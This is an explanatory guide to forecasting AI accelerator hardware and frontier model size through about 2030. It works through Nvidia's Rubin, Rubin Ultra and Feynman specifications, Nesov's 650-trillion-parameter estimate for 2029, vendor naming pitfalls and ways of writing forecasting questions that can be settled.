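# How to make dated forecasts of AI hardware and model size before the hardware is specified

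## The quantities in a hardware and model-size forecast

A hardware and model-size forecast estimates how much computing equipment AI companies will have at a future date and how large a model they could train and run on it. AI chip makers announce a product's name and year long before its specifications, so a forecast for 2029 or 2030 includes both chips that customers already own and chips that nobody outside the maker can fully describe.

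*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an estimate of the largest language model that a leading AI company could train and serve (run for its users) in 2029. The estimate is 650 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model stores and adjusts during training, compared with 10 trillion for the largest models of 2026. For training, Nesov assumes the company uses Rubin, a chip that Nvidia already sells, so the chip's speed is public and he has to guess how many of them the company will own. For serving, he calculates that a model of that size is too large to run at a useful speed even on racks of Rubin Ultra, the next chip in the series, which he estimates can handle at most 442 trillion parameters. He therefore assumes the company will serve the model on Feynman, the generation due in 2028, and he had to supply his own figures for Feynman's memory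 per chip, memory speed and number of chips in a rack.

Nesov's assumptions give Feynman systems a ceiling of 1,700 trillion parameters, so the real hardware could fall well short of those assumptions without changing the answer. If Feynman systems are not in place at all, the answer drops by about a third, to 442 trillion. This comparison is arithmetic on Nesov's figures; he does not make it. The binding constraint is the limit that a calculation reaches first, which therefore sets the answer. For 2029, that constraint is the computation available for training if Feynman arrives, and memory if it does not.

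Regulators need estimates of future hardware and model size when they base legal duties on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028 (a 90% interval), up from about 30 at the time of writing. The paper extrapolates total computation rather than working up from particular chips, but its forecast still depends on hardware because the growth rate it weights most heavily assumes that chips become 1.65 times as efficient every year. People who plan safety research also need these estimates, since a method that takes three years to develop has to work on the models of three years from now. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI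 will reach given abilities, use hardware estimates as an input. The scenario *AI 2027* has its own compute forecast, and one reader of Nesov's post asked Daniel Kokotajlo, who led that project, for his view of the post.

### From compute die to rack

An accelerator is a processor built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. The compute die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. The package is the finished part that goes into a machine, and it may hold one, two or four compute dies. NVIDIA's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists two compute dies for Rubin, and Rubin Ultra is to have four.

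"GPU" can mean the die or the package, and Nvidia has used it both ways. In March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025), chief executive Jensen Huang said that the company had misnamed its NVL72 rack, which holds 72 packages of two dies each. Nvidia therefore called the Rubin rack NVL144. That rack now ships as NVL72, and NVL144 is now the name of the Rubin Ultra rack, which has 144 packages and 576 dies. The same article mixes up the two counts. It divides the Rubin Ultra rack's memory bandwidth by 576, gets 8 TB/s, and says this looks like a step backwards. Rubin's figure at the time was 13 TB/s, but that was for a package of two dies. Rubin therefore had 6.5 TB/s per die, less than Rubin Ultra's 8 TB/s.

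Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second, and a figure in FLOP/s is useful only with its number format. BF16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four (NVFP4 is Nvidia's version of FP4). Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take up less memory and a chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia rates a Rubin package at 35 petaFLOP/s, or 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for training in FP4. Nesov's figures for the same package are 17.5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 and about 4 in BF16. A forecaster who applied the FP4 rating to a training run in BF16 would overstate the speed almost ninefold. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin, 50 petaFLOP/s, applies to inference, the running of a finished model, and depends on a compression feature in the chip.

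High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips beside the compute dies. Its capacity, in gigabytes or terabytes, limits how many parameters fit. Its bandwidth, in terabytes per second, limits how fast a large model can produce text, because the hardware has to read the parameters again at every step. A Rubin package has 288 GB of HBM at 19.2 TB/s, so reading all of it once takes 15 milliseconds. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) reports that Nvidia lowered the bandwidth figure from 22 TB/s in September 2026.

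A scale-up system is a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work on one model almost as a single machine. For Rubin, this is one rack. Hardwareluxx's *Für Vera Rubin* lists 20.7 TB of HBM across the rack's 72 packages, compared with 31 TB for Helios, AMD's competing rack. Connections between racks are much slower than those inside, so adding racks does not enlarge the scale-up system. The standard Nvidia installation that Lockwood describes has eight racks and 576 packages, which makes it eight scale-up systems.

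### From fleet to model

A company's fleet is all the accelerators it can use, and analysts usually give its size in gigawatts. Nesov assumes 225 kW for a Rubin rack and perhaps 10% more for networking, which gives about 580,000 compute dies per gigawatt. That gigawatt is IT power, which covers the computing equipment but not its cooling. A forecaster who treats a whole site's power as IT power will overestimate the number of chips.

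Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. It equals the number of dies, times their rated FLOP/s, times the length of the run in seconds, times utilization, which is the share of the rated speed that a real run achieves. It is also roughly six FLOP for every parameter in use and every token, where tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. A given amount of training compute can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* points to Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took more training compute than Llama 2 70B at the same size. Developers choose a model's size within the limits set by hardware, and they have a reason to choose a smaller model because it costs less to serve.

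Nesov assumes that the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. Many layers of such a model contain a set of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The hardware must store every expert but computes only with the chosen ones. Total parameters are all the numbers the model stores, and they determine how much memory it needs. Active parameters are those it uses for any one token, and they determine how much compute training takes. Sparsity is total parameters divided by active parameters, so at 30x sparsity the model uses one parameter in thirty for each token. (Chip makers also speak of "sparse" FLOP/s, which is a property of the hardware unrelated to this ratio.) The experts sit on different accelerators and tokens have to travel between them, which is why NVIDIA emphasizes the links inside a rack so much.

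In FP4 each parameter takes half a byte, so a model with 650 trillion parameters needs 325 TB of memory for its weights. That would fill the HBM in about 16 Rubin racks, leaving no memory for handling users' requests.

The table follows Nesov's 2029 model along the whole chain.

| Step | Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die (Rubin) | Speed in FP8 | 8.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Nvidia's rating |
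| Rack (Rubin) | Power, with networking | About 250 kW for 144 dies | Nesov's estimate |
| Company fleet, late 2028 | IT power | 17 GW | Nesov's estimate, anchored to one of global AI compute |
| Training run | Part of the fleet in use | 5 GW, or 2.9 million dies | Nesov's guess |
| Training run | Training compute | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Calculated, assuming three months at 40% utilization |
| Training data | Unique tokens | 200 trillion, read 2.9 times | Amount assumed, repetition calculated |
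| Model | Active parameters | 22 trillion | Calculated |
| Model | Total parameters | 650 trillion | Calculated, assuming 30x sparsity |
| Serving system (Feynman, eight racks) | HBM capacity | 590 TB | Assumed |

Only the first row is a specification that the maker has published. Even with every chip data sheet up to 2030, a forecaster would still have to guess several of the others: what share of its chips a company uses for one training run, how much text it has, and how sparse it makes the model.

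### Four levels of knowledge

As of December 2026, the hardware in a forecast to about 2030 falls into four categories: shipping, partly specified, announced with few specifications, and not yet named.

Nvidia confirmed in its quarterly results of 17 November 2026 that Rubin is shipping. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that racks are running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, and that Nvidia puts first production shipments at nearly $20 billion. A forecaster can take Rubin's speed and memory from Nvidia's documents, and customers can now check those figures. How many chips each AI company will get is still uncertain.

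Rubin Ultra is partly specified. Nvidia has announced four compute dies per package, 1 TB of HBM4E (a faster successor to Rubin's HBM4), 100 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and a new rack, Kyber, with 144 packages. However, Nesov expects shorter memory stacks than Nvidia first planned, which would give about 770 GB per package, and he assumes nearly twice the memory bandwidth implied by the 2025 rack figures. The date is also uncertain. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis claims that Kyber has been delayed to 2028, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, but Tu (2026) reports in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack* that Nvidia denies this.

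Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap schedules Feynman for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) lists the planned technologies: stacked compute dies, custom HBM, and optical links that could join as many as 1,152 packages into one scale-up system. It gives no memory capacity, bandwidth or FLOP/s. Outsiders disagree about the type of memory. Tom's Hardware thinks a variant of HBM4E most likely, while *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), relays industry talk of HBM5. On Nesov's estimates, the choice would mean either roughly 4 or 5.6 TB/s per stack, a large enough difference to change how fast a very large model could answer.

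Rubin HPC belongs at the same level, although Nvidia announced it only on 16 November 2026, at the SC26 supercomputing conference in Chicago. It is a Rubin chip for scientific simulation and data analysis, due in 2028. According to Nvidia's announcement, quoted in Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC GPU At SC26* (2026), it will have more than 50,000 CUDA cores (Nvidia's general-purpose arithmetic units), hardware that speeds up access to scattered data, and seventh-generation NVLink, the company's link between GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not give the chip's HBM capacity or bandwidth. The article suggests that the package probably has four dies, because today's two-die Rubin has 28,672 cores. That is a fair inference, but Nvidia has not confirmed it. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026) lists the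 number of dies as unknown, along with the chip's speed in the formats that simulations use and the bandwidth of the new NVLink. TechRadar's *Nvidia finally reveals new Rubin GPU with almost 3X more CUDA cores* (2026) points out that there are no independent tests either.

The CUDA core count, the one hard number in the announcement, does not help a model-size forecast much. AI training runs mainly on separate matrix units, Tensor Cores, whose FP8 or FP4 speed can't be inferred from that count. Since Nvidia is selling the chip for simulation, it seems reasonable to leave Rubin HPC out of a forecast of an AI company's fleet until specifications or orders suggest otherwise.

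Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap stops at 2028 and names no architecture after Feynman. Nvidia has lately introduced a new architecture every two years with an upgrade in between, which suggests an improved Feynman in 2029 and a new architecture in 2030. Nesov includes a "second-year Feynman", which is not on the roadmap, but makes no estimate for anything later. This limits his forecast less than one might expect, because companies train on hardware that has been in production for some time. His 2029 model trains on Rubin, a 2026 chip, and his 2031 model trains on the first Feynman systems. Chips that have no name today would mostly affect models from 2032 onward.

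## Writing a question that can be settled

"When will Feynman arrive?" has at least six answers, because "arrive" could refer to any of six events. Nvidia announces the chip, customers test samples, and the first production units ship. Later, customers have enough racks running to serve users at scale. An AI company then trains a large model on the chip and releases it months afterwards. One forecaster may answer 2025 and another 2031 even though they agree on when each event will happen.

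Rubin shows how wide the gaps can be between a chip's naming, its announced production and its shipment. Nvidia first named the Rubin GPU in June 2024, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026). In a March 2026 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that sampling was going "incredibly well", that Microsoft had a first rack running and that "we are in full production", according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). But the first production shipments came in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A question about when Rubin would be "in production" could therefore have resolved in March or in the autumn, depending on whether it counted Nvidia's statement or production shipments.

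"Volume" is just as ambiguous. 聯合新聞網 reports industry talk that a shortage of HBM4 has pushed Rubin's volume ramp from the end of 2026 into the first half of 2027, and that the older GB300 servers are still the mainstay. Nvidia calls Rubin the fastest product ramp in its history. Both accounts can be true, because Rubin's nearly $20 billion is a lot for a new product but less than a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that quarter. A question that defined volume as $10 billion of revenue in a quarter would already have resolved "yes", while one that required most of Nvidia's data-center revenue would still be open.

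Feynman has passed only the first of these events. *Nvidia unveils AI GPU roadmap for 2026-2028 with Rubin and Feynman architectures* (Chen and Chen, 2025) reported that Nvidia put it on the public roadmap in March 2025. The roadmap still lists it for 2028. The later dates in the table come from Nesov's post, which assumes customers need about a year after a release to install enough systems.

| Event | Rubin | Feynman |
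|---|---|---|
| Announcement | June 2024 | March 2025 |
| Samples | By March 2026 | No date published |
| First production shipments | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | 2028, if that is what the roadmap year means |
| Volume deployment | 2027 (Nesov's assumption) | 2029 (Nesov's assumption) |
| Training of one of the largest models | About the end of 2028 (Nesov's estimate) | About the end of 2030 (Nesov's estimate) |
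| Release of that model | 2029 (Nesov's estimate) | 2031 (Nesov's estimate) |

The training row uses the phrase "one of the largest models" because an engineer could settle a question about "the first model trained on Feynman" by training a toy model on a sample chip. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists trivial pathways like this among the common failures. A minimum size, such as 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute, removes the problem.

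### Rewriting a vague question

The forecasting platform Metaculus contrasts "When will the United States collapse?", which it calls a poor question, with one about the country's score in a named annual report. The same treatment works on "Will Feynman ship in volume by the end of 2028?" One possible version, with an illustrative threshold of about half of Rubin's first-quarter revenue, is:

> Will Nvidia report at least $10 billion of revenue from the Feynman platform in a single fiscal quarter ending on or before 31 January 2029? Nvidia's published results for that quarter settle the question. If Nvidia has given no Feynman figure by 31 March 2029, the central estimate in Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset, as it stands on 30 June 2029, settles it. If that dataset has no estimate either, a person named in advance decides from press and analyst reports by 31 July 2029. "Feynman" means the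 data-center GPU architecture that follows Rubin Ultra on Nvidia's March 2026 roadmap, whatever name Nvidia sells it under.

The event is now a reported sale, because Nvidia publishes revenue but rarely unit counts. The unit is dollars in one quarter, which avoids confusing dies with packages. The deadline has moved by a month because Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so no set of results would show sales up to 31 December. The clause about the name is there in case Nvidia again moves a label from one rack to another, as it did with NVL144.

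Revenue depends on prices as well as volume, so if Nvidia doubles its prices, a question about revenue can resolve "yes" on half as many chips. A forecaster who cares about computing power may prefer to ask about packages or gigawatts and accept that the answer will be an estimate.

The fallback matters because the named source may never confirm the event, or may disappear. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. A question that relied on a statement from him would have lost its source that day.

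No writer can foresee every dispute over a question that runs for years. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. By the end of 2021 it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the parties needed an arbiter. *Systematizing epistemics: principles for resolving forecasts* describes two options, fixing the details in advance or stating the intention and a procedure for deciding the details later. The Feynman question combines them, with rules for the likely problems (a new name, no published figure) and a named person to decide the rest.

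The short title needs the same care because many readers see nothing else. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check on whether the headline is stronger or weaker than the resolution criteria. "Feynman in volume by 2028" would fail that check, while "Feynman revenue of $10 billion in a quarter by January 2029" would pass.

### A value at a date, or a date for a value

A forecaster can fix the date and give a distribution over the value, such as how much training compute the largest model of 2029 will have used, or instead fix the value and give a distribution over the date, such as when a training run will first reach 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Nesov fixes the date throughout, with one figure for each year from 2023 to 2031.

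For a quantity that never falls, the two forms contain the same information. The probability that the quantity reaches a threshold by a given date equals the probability that it is at or above that threshold on that date. This holds for the size of the largest training run so far. The size of the newest leading model can fall, as Epoch AI has found, so a writer who wants to move between the two forms should ask about the largest model to date.

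A quick conversion needs only the growth rate. If a forecast of the value is off by a factor *k*, and the quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, the error in the date is

ln *k* / ln *g* years.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles in ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years, or about five months. If actual compute is twice the forecast, it reaches the threshold about five months earlier than predicted, and if it is half the forecast, about five months later.

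This calculation treats the growth rate as known, but Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year. The interval hardly affects the time needed to grow by a factor of two, which is about five months at 5x, six at 4x and a little under five at 6x. It matters much more over a long extrapolation. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Nesov's figure for 2029 is 160 times larger. That increase takes 3.2 years at 5x a year, 3.7 at 4x and 2.8 at 6x, so uncertainty about the rate alone spreads the date over ten months.

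Future growth may also fall outside the historical interval. Nesov's estimates of training compute rise by an average of only 2.8x a year from 2026 to 2031. They quadruple between the models of 2028 and 2029, then grow by a quarter in the following year. If real compute were half of what he expects in every year, the 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP that he forecasts for 2029 would come about 19 months late. If it were double, that amount would come about six months early. This range is lopsided because growth on his path is fast before 2029 and slow after it. A symmetrical range of dates is usually wrong when a forecaster expects growth to slow.

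The purpose of the forecast should decide whether the question asks for a value on a fixed date or the date when a threshold is reached. A regulator who wants to know how many models a rule will cover in 2028 needs a value, while a research team that must finish a method before models reach a certain size needs a date. Forecasters can score a fixed-date question on a known day, whereas a threshold may not be reached for years. A forecast of a date must also include some probability that the threshold is never reached.

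The range of answers offered can distort either form of question. Metaculus advises question writers to choose a range that is likely to contain the outcome. For a quantity that grows fivefold a year, that means a range of several powers of ten, on a logarithmic scale.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks for a probability assuming something else happens first. For example, if Feynman ships in volume by the end of 2028, will an AI company release a model with more than 500 trillion total parameters by the end of 2029? If Feynman does not ship in time, nobody scores the question.

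The forecaster also needs a question for the case where Feynman does not ship in time. Suppose, for illustration, that Feynman has a 60% chance of shipping in time, and that the probability of such a model is 30% if it does and 5% if it does not. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 20%. A reader who knows more about Nvidia's supply chain can replace the 60% and keep the two conditional probabilities.

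A conditional question is worth the extra work when one event would change the answer a lot and people will know about that event well before the outcome. Nesov's 2029 model is too large for Rubin Ultra but not for Feynman, so a 2029 forecast should be conditional on Feynman's timing. Feynman makes no difference to his 2028 model, which has 240 trillion parameters and which he expects companies to serve on Rubin Ultra in the new Kyber racks. His ceiling for Rubin in the existing racks is 83 trillion, so a 2028 forecast should be conditional on Kyber, whose timing SemiAnalysis and Nvidia disagree about.

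A condition that almost certainly will or won't happen adds nothing, and a vague one such as "Feynman arrives" turns one question into two that can't be resolved. Readers can also easily mistake the gap between the two answers for the effect of the chip. If Feynman ships on time, there is probably also enough memory, enough electricity and strong demand for AI, each of which would make larger models more likely anyway.

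### Costa's audit of the public record

A well-written question still needs data to settle it. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but concluded that the records could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. The resulting paper, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, instead audits those records as they stood on 12 August 2026. It covers 12 benchmark versions and 62 AI systems, of which 35 are open-weight (anyone can download the model) and 27 are closed.

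Costa wanted to relate training compute to ability, which he measured by the 50% time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. This horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. Only seven systems in the sample have both figures. Training compute is missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release of 2026. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute figure, but none has a METR horizon.

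The gaps are harder to fill because they are concentrated among closed models, whose developers have largely stopped disclosing compute. An analyst who treats the missing figures as random will draw conclusions about the most advanced models from older and more open ones.

Costa found two further problems. The first is that benchmarks can change after a forecast is made. METR revised its time-horizon test, and on a line fitted to the seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a constant factor would not convert old scores to new. Seven systems are too few to establish this relationship precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take roughly 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions, depending on the benchmark. The second problem is that the evidence comes from few sources. METR's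 programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, and any flaw in its method would affect them all. Costa reviewed 56 other sources and found 16 useful kinds of measurement, none of which could replace the rest.

He asks every dated forecast to report at least six things:

1. what exactly the forecast is about, and which systems it covers;
2. the benchmark and its version, any changes to its test items, and how its scores relate to those of earlier versions;
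3. the exact model tested, with its software, tools, scoring method and computing budget;
4. the cases in which both the predictor and the outcome are known, and how the forecaster treats missing data;
5. where the evidence comes from, how far the sources depend on one another, and whether anyone has replicated it independently;
6. a test against past outcomes, with its rules fixed beforehand.

Costa chose the audit's 62 systems himself and lists four known ones that he left out, so "19 of 27" describes his sample and is not an industry-wide rate. The paper is a single-author preprint. It uses only public evidence, and developers may know far more about their own systems. The central finding is still easy to believe because it comes from counting which figures exist, not from a statistical model.

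Costa wrote the list for forecasts of ability, but most of it applies to hardware too. A hardware forecast should specify the number format and whether it means a die or a package, just as a forecast of ability should specify the benchmark version. Nesov's post does well on stating its assumptions but less well on the first item. The post calculates upper bounds on the size of models that companies could serve, and then the sizes that training compute allows, but in the comments he describes the claim as saying that models "will probably be at least about this big". A model of 300 trillion parameters in 2029 would be consistent with a ceiling of 650 trillion but would count against a floor of 650 trillion. Readers also cannot easily test his method on earlier models, because his figures for their training compute are mostly inferences.

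### When developers disclose nothing

Suppose a question asks whether anyone has trained a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The answer is no according to Epoch AI's list of known training runs, where the largest, Grok 4, used half that amount. Nesov infers 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, which makes the answer yes. The writer has to choose between asking what happened and asking what a named source will report. Only the second kind of question is sure to resolve, and its wording should make clear that the source's report decides the answer.

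Epoch AI is the most useful such source for hardware. It tracks data centers through satellite images and building permits, and publishes estimates of chip sales and of which companies own the chips. It also estimates how much compute five leading AI developers use, with 90% intervals. It expresses these amounts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

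When the dataset gives an interval instead of a single value, the question needs a rule for resolving it. A strict rule resolves the question "yes" only if the whole interval lies above the threshold and "no" only if it all lies below, and leaves the cases in between to a later edition of the dataset. A looser rule uses the central estimate. The strict rule leaves more questions open, but under the looser one a small revision can flip the answer. Under either rule, the writer should name the edition of the dataset by date.

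If no one publishes an estimate of the quantity itself, a proxy may be enough. Nesov estimates undisclosed training compute from electrical power, chip counts, rumors and interviews. The proxy has to be defined exactly, as his discussion of Anthropic shows. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the company's own computing capacity at about 3 GW at the end of 2026. When a reader objected that the analyst Dylan Patel had said 5 or 6 GW, Nesov replied that Patel's figure includes the capacity on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Anthropic's models to their own customers. Nesov estimates that AI companies' power is growing about 3x a year. At that rate, the difference between the two definitions equals about half a year of growth.

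Each step away from the proxy adds error. On Nesov's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin provides about two and a half times as much training compute as a gigawatt of Blackwell over the same period, so knowing the power settles a question about compute only if the type of chip is also known. Model size is even harder to infer from compute, and it can't be seen in satellite images. Price is a weak check on model size. Nesov estimates that his 240-trillion-parameter model of 2028 might cost users about $33 per million input tokens, but he also thinks current prices may include a gross margin above 70%, so a company could charge much less for the same model.

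Third-party estimates are also often based on the same power figures and chip counts as the forecast, and may rely on the same guess about utilization. If that guess is wrong, the forecast and the estimate used to resolve it will both be wrong, and the forecast will appear correct. Naming a source that uses different evidence can reduce this risk, such as building permits for a forecast based on chip sales.

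## Reading a vendor's roadmap

In March 2025, Nvidia showed a slide for a planned rack of Rubin Ultra packages, then called NVL576. The figures were 15 exaFLOP/s (15 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) in FP4, 5 exaFLOP/s in FP8, 4.6 PB/s of memory bandwidth, 365 TB of "fast memory" and 1.5 PB/s over NVLink. A forecaster can't compare these with AMD's figures, or even with Nvidia's own for Rubin, without knowing what each total includes.

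### From a slide to comparable figures

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, describe three Nvidia conventions that they call "Jensen math" after Jensen Huang. Nvidia quotes its headline speeds with sparsity, adds together the two directions of a link, and at that keynote began to count dies as GPUs. Number formats and types of memory cause further confusion. Six questions catch most of the errors:

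1. Does the total count dies, packages or racks? The 576 in the slide's NVL576 is a number of dies, so the rack has 144 packages of four dies each.
2. Is the arithmetic dense or sparse? Nvidia's chips can skip some calculations when a fixed share of a model's numbers are zero, and a sparse rating assumes that they do. Nvidia's older H100 chip manages 989 teraFLOP/s dense in a 16-bit format, but Nvidia quotes 1,979. Patel and colleagues say that no one uses the sparse mode.
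3. Which number format does the rating use? Rubin is almost nine times faster in FP4 than in BF16.
4. Is the rating for training or for inference? Nvidia gives Rubin 35 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for training and 50 for inference.
5. Does the bandwidth count one direction or both? Nvidia's 1.8 TB/s for the NVLink generation before Rubin's is 0.9 TB/s each way. Network engineers normally quote one direction.
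6. Is the memory HBM alone? "Fast memory" also includes LPDDR, the slower memory attached to a rack's CPUs.

The table applies these questions to the Rubin Ultra slide.

| Figure on the slide | Per package | Per die | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 exaFLOP/s, FP4 inference | 104 petaFLOP/s | 26 petaFLOP/s | Nvidia's own package figure is 100, so it rounded the total up |
| 5 exaFLOP/s, FP8 training | 35 petaFLOP/s | 8.7 petaFLOP/s | Almost the same per die as Rubin |
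| 4.6 PB/s of memory bandwidth | 32 TB/s | 8 TB/s | HBM only |
| 365 TB of fast memory | 1 TB of HBM | 256 GB of HBM | After removing 218 TB of LPDDR |
| 1.5 PB/s over NVLink | 10.4 TB/s | 2.6 TB/s | Both directions, so 5.2 TB/s each way per package |

The FP8 row provides a check on the others. Rubin Ultra is an upgrade of Rubin with more dies, so its speed per die should be close to Rubin's 8.75 petaFLOP/s. A forecaster who gets a number two or four times larger has probably divided by the wrong count.

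Nvidia's slides listed both 365 TB and 150 TB for the rack's memory. Patel and colleagues explain that the smaller figure counts only HBM, about 147 TB across 144 packages with 1 TB each, and the larger one adds about 218 TB of LPDDR from 144 CPUs with 1.5 TB each. Using 365 TB to work out how large a model fits in HBM would overstate the limit by a factor of two and a half. Nvidia listed 75 TB of fast memory for the Rubin rack, which has 20.7 TB of HBM, so the same mistake there would overstate the limit more than threefold.

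Fast memory can also change while HBM stays the same. By March 2026 the rack's design had 72 CPUs instead of 144, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*. At 1.5 TB per CPU, that would cut total fast memory from 365 TB to about 255 TB. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* describes a similar cut in the Rubin rack's CPU memory, from about 54 TB to 28 TB.

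The 2025 NVLink figure doesn't agree with later ones. Shilov reported in March 2026, in *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, that the new generation of NVLink would stay at 3.6 TB/s. For 144 packages that is 518 TB/s, about a third of the 2025 total. Nvidia may have lowered its plans, or it may have counted the links differently in 2025. The later figure is safer to use.

### Names that changed meaning

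Nvidia has reused labels across different machines and has given some machines more than one label. The table's die counts for Rubin Ultra assume four dies per package.

| Name | Date of this use | Hardware | Racks | Packages | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | March 2025 | Rubin | 1 | 72 | 144 |
| NVL72 | From January 2026 | Rubin (the same rack) | 1 | 72 | 144 |
| NVL576 | March 2025 | Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack | 1 | 144 | 576 |
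| NVL144 | March 2026 | Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack | 1 | 144 | 576 |
| NVL576 | March 2026 | Rubin Ultra in eight 72-package racks | 8 | 576 | 2,304 |
| NVL1152 | March 2026 | Feynman in eight Kyber racks | 8 | 1,152 | Not published |

A reader who took the 2025 NVL144 to mean 144 packages would estimate the Rubin rack's FP4 performance at 7.2 exaFLOP/s, twice its rating. The same mistake with the 2025 NVL576 would give 590 TB of HBM instead of 147 TB, a factor of four. A reader who applied the old meaning to the 2026 NVL576 would undercount, getting 144 packages instead of 576. The largest error comes from assuming that the 2026 NVL576 is still a single rack. A reader who did so would count 576,000 packages in a plan for 1,000 racks, which would actually hold 72,000.

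The Rubin Ultra NVL576 would use optical links to join eight racks into a single scale-up system, unlike Nvidia's standard group of eight Rubin racks. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to build it only in small numbers for testing, so a forecast of what companies will own in 2028 should not assume they will have it.

The name NVL1152 has also changed meaning. In 2025, Patel and colleagues used it for a possible Kyber rack of 288 four-die packages. A year later it meant a Feynman system with 1,152 packages. Whenever a name appears, a forecaster should therefore record the number of racks, packages and dies, and the date of the source.

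### Rubin from announcement to shipment

Rubin is the best test of how much a published specification can change, because Nvidia announced Rubin's main figures in March 2025 and shipped the first production units about a year and a half later. The figures below are per package.

| Date | Occasion | Memory bandwidth | FP4 speed | NVLink, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GTC, Nvidia's own conference | 13 TB/s | 50 petaFLOP/s | 3.6 TB/s |
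| September 2025 | Revised target | 20.5 TB/s | — | — |
| January 2026 | CES trade show | 22 TB/s | 50 for inference, 35 for training | 3.6 TB/s |
| 1–11 September 2026 | Edit to the product page | 19.2 TB/s | 50 and 35 | 3 TB/s |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | First production shipments | 19.2 TB/s | 50 and 35 | 3 TB/s |

The bandwidth rose by 69% and then fell by 13%, while capacity stayed at 288 GB. FP8 speed hardly changed either. In 2025 Nvidia announced 1.2 exaFLOP/s for the rack, which works out at 16.7 petaFLOP/s per package, compared with 17.5 now.

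The FP4 headline figure stayed at 50 petaFLOP/s, but outsiders misunderstood it. In 2025, Patel and colleagues described it as dense. NVIDIA's product page for the rack now labels it as sparse in a footnote and lists 35 petaFLOP/s as the dense figure for training. Using 50 in a training calculation would therefore have overstated the dense speed by 43%. Halving the headline figure, which works for the H100, would have given 25, which is too low. The ratio between sparse and dense speed differs from one generation to the next, so a forecaster has to look it up.

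A short calculation shows what the changes in bandwidth required from memory makers. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, or pins, so

bandwidth in GB/s = number of stacks × 2,048 × speed per pin in Gb/s ÷ 8.

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, specifies up to 8 Gb/s per pin for HBM4. At that speed, Rubin's eight stacks would deliver 16.4 TB/s. The original figure of 13 TB/s required about 6.3 Gb/s per pin, which is within the standard, but 22 TB/s required 10.7 Gb/s. Even the reduced figure of 19.2 TB/s requires 9.4 Gb/s per pin, 17% above the standard.

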